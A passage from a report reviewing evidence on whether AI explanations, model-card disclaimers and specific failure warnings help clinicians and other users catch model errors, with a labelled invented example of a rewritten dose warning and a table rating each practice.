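Of these studies, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers comes closest to receiver synthesis. The researchers asked users to describe in their own words where an AI made mistakes. Only half did so correctly. Those users also performed better afterwards, but this may be because more careful people are better at both tasks.

### Explanations and a biased model

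Many AI products show an explanation with each answer, often by highlighting part of an image. Some buyers treat these explanations as a safeguard. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether they protect people from a biased model.

One study tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, they read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Roughly half saw explanations with the AI's predictions. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the model was systematically biased, and the explanations did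 not make up for the bias.

The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were trained professionals working in their own field, so expertise doesn't guarantee that people will catch a bad model. The result is a serious problem for anyone who offers explanations instead of warnings. The study did not test descriptions of specific failures, so it isn't evidence against them. An explanation shows what led the model to one answer, and the clinician still has to work out from it that the model is biased. A failure description would state the bias directly, for example that the model finds too much pneumonia in smokers (an invented case).

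Explanations of an AI's predictions may add little even when the model is good. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. In another experiment, with 118 non-experts, one type of explanation beat two others on understanding, trust and satisfaction, although higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

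### Counting harm

Accuracy is a closer measure of safety than downloads or preference, but an online worker who confuses two woodpeckers harms nobody. Real mistakes also differ in seriousness, so a warning that prevents ten spelling errors but causes one wrong dose improves accuracy and leaves patients worse off.

A trial that measured harm would not have to be enormous. Suppose clinics use a chatbot to draft replies to patients, and staff miss a wrong dose in 2% of the replies about medicines. A developer could send half the clinics a general disclaimer and the other half a specific warning. Pharmacists who didn't know which message each clinic had received would check the doses in a random sample of the replies that reached patients. If the specific warning cut the rate to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 checked replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.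 It would need more to allow for differences between clinics.

### A disclaimer rewritten

Liang and colleagues examined the model cards of the 100 most downloaded models in 2022 and found that 89% of the limitations sections contained a general disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is "not intended for production".

The chatbot in the imagined trial might come with the warning "The assistant can make mistakes. Always use your professional judgement." This gives a nurse no reason to treat one reply differently from another. The version below and its figures are also invented.

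| Part | New text | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "When a patient mixes Malay and English in one message, the assistant may give the wrong dose." | Naming the woodpeckers improved accuracy on them (Cabrera and colleagues) |
| Frequency | "In our test, 25 of 200 such replies were wrong." | Indirect: Cabrera and colleagues and Mozannar and colleagues gave users accuracy figures, but neither team tested a warning without one |
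| Sign | "The wrong replies often leave out how many times a day to take the medicine." | Teaching people to recognise groups of cases helped in one of two tasks (Mozannar and colleagues) |
| Action | "Don't send the dose. Look it up in the clinic's drug guide." | Warnings without an action did nothing for the flagged hotel reviews (Cabrera and colleagues) |

Nobody repeated the hotel-review experiment with an instruction added, so the evidence for including an action comes from the failure without one. But it fits the Chicago study of interns, whose colleagues were much more likely to take in tasks and contingency plans than plain facts. No experiment has tested all four changes together.

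Telling people about the sign could do harm, because a nurse who learns that wrong replies often leave out the number of daily doses may stop checking the replies that include it. Cabrera and colleagues believe that their descriptions led people to rely more on the AI for the items without a warning. This helped in their experiment, because the AI was right on 95% of those items, but it would be dangerous for a product whose developer has found only some of the failures. Some practitioners in the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed similarly worried that a detailed list of concerns would give readers a false sense of security. The warning should therefore add that replies without the sign can also be wrong.

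A developer also has to choose which failures to warn about. Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only those that are common or serious, because people start to ignore constant warnings. They cite an experiment in which more detail about a model made people worse at spotting its errors. Thirty warnings as long as the one above would fill several pages. The remaining failures could stay in the full card for the clinic's technical staff.

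The warning would probably work best beside the reply it concerns, as in the woodpecker experiment. Software can easily detect a message in two languages. Staff can still ignore the warning, as detectives in Detroit ignored one on paper, so the clinic could also block the reply until somebody enters a dose from the drug guide.

### The evidence for each practice

In the table below, "low" means researchers compared groups of people and measured their decisions, but the benefit was small or appeared in only some tasks. "Very low" means they measured only opinions. The ratings apply only to AI. Receiver synthesis has some support from hospitals, but only as part of the I-PASS programme.

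| Practice | Best evidence with AI | Outcome | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific failure descriptions | Better accuracy on woodpeckers, but no significant overall gain over an AI without descriptions (Cabrera and colleagues) | Decisions | Low |
| User training | A gain of 5.4 points on traffic lights and none on exam questions (Mozannar and colleagues) | Decisions | Low |
| Layout | Nearly all of 23 volunteers preferred a new layout (Yang and colleagues) | Preference | Very low |
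| General disclaimers | None of these experiments tested one. People who knew only an AI's overall accuracy did worse on woodpeckers than people without AI (Cabrera and colleagues) | Decisions, indirectly | No direct evidence |
| Receiver synthesis | None of these experiments tested it between a developer and an operator. Half of the users in one study could correctly describe where an AI failed (Mozannar and colleagues) | Understanding, indirectly | No direct evidence |
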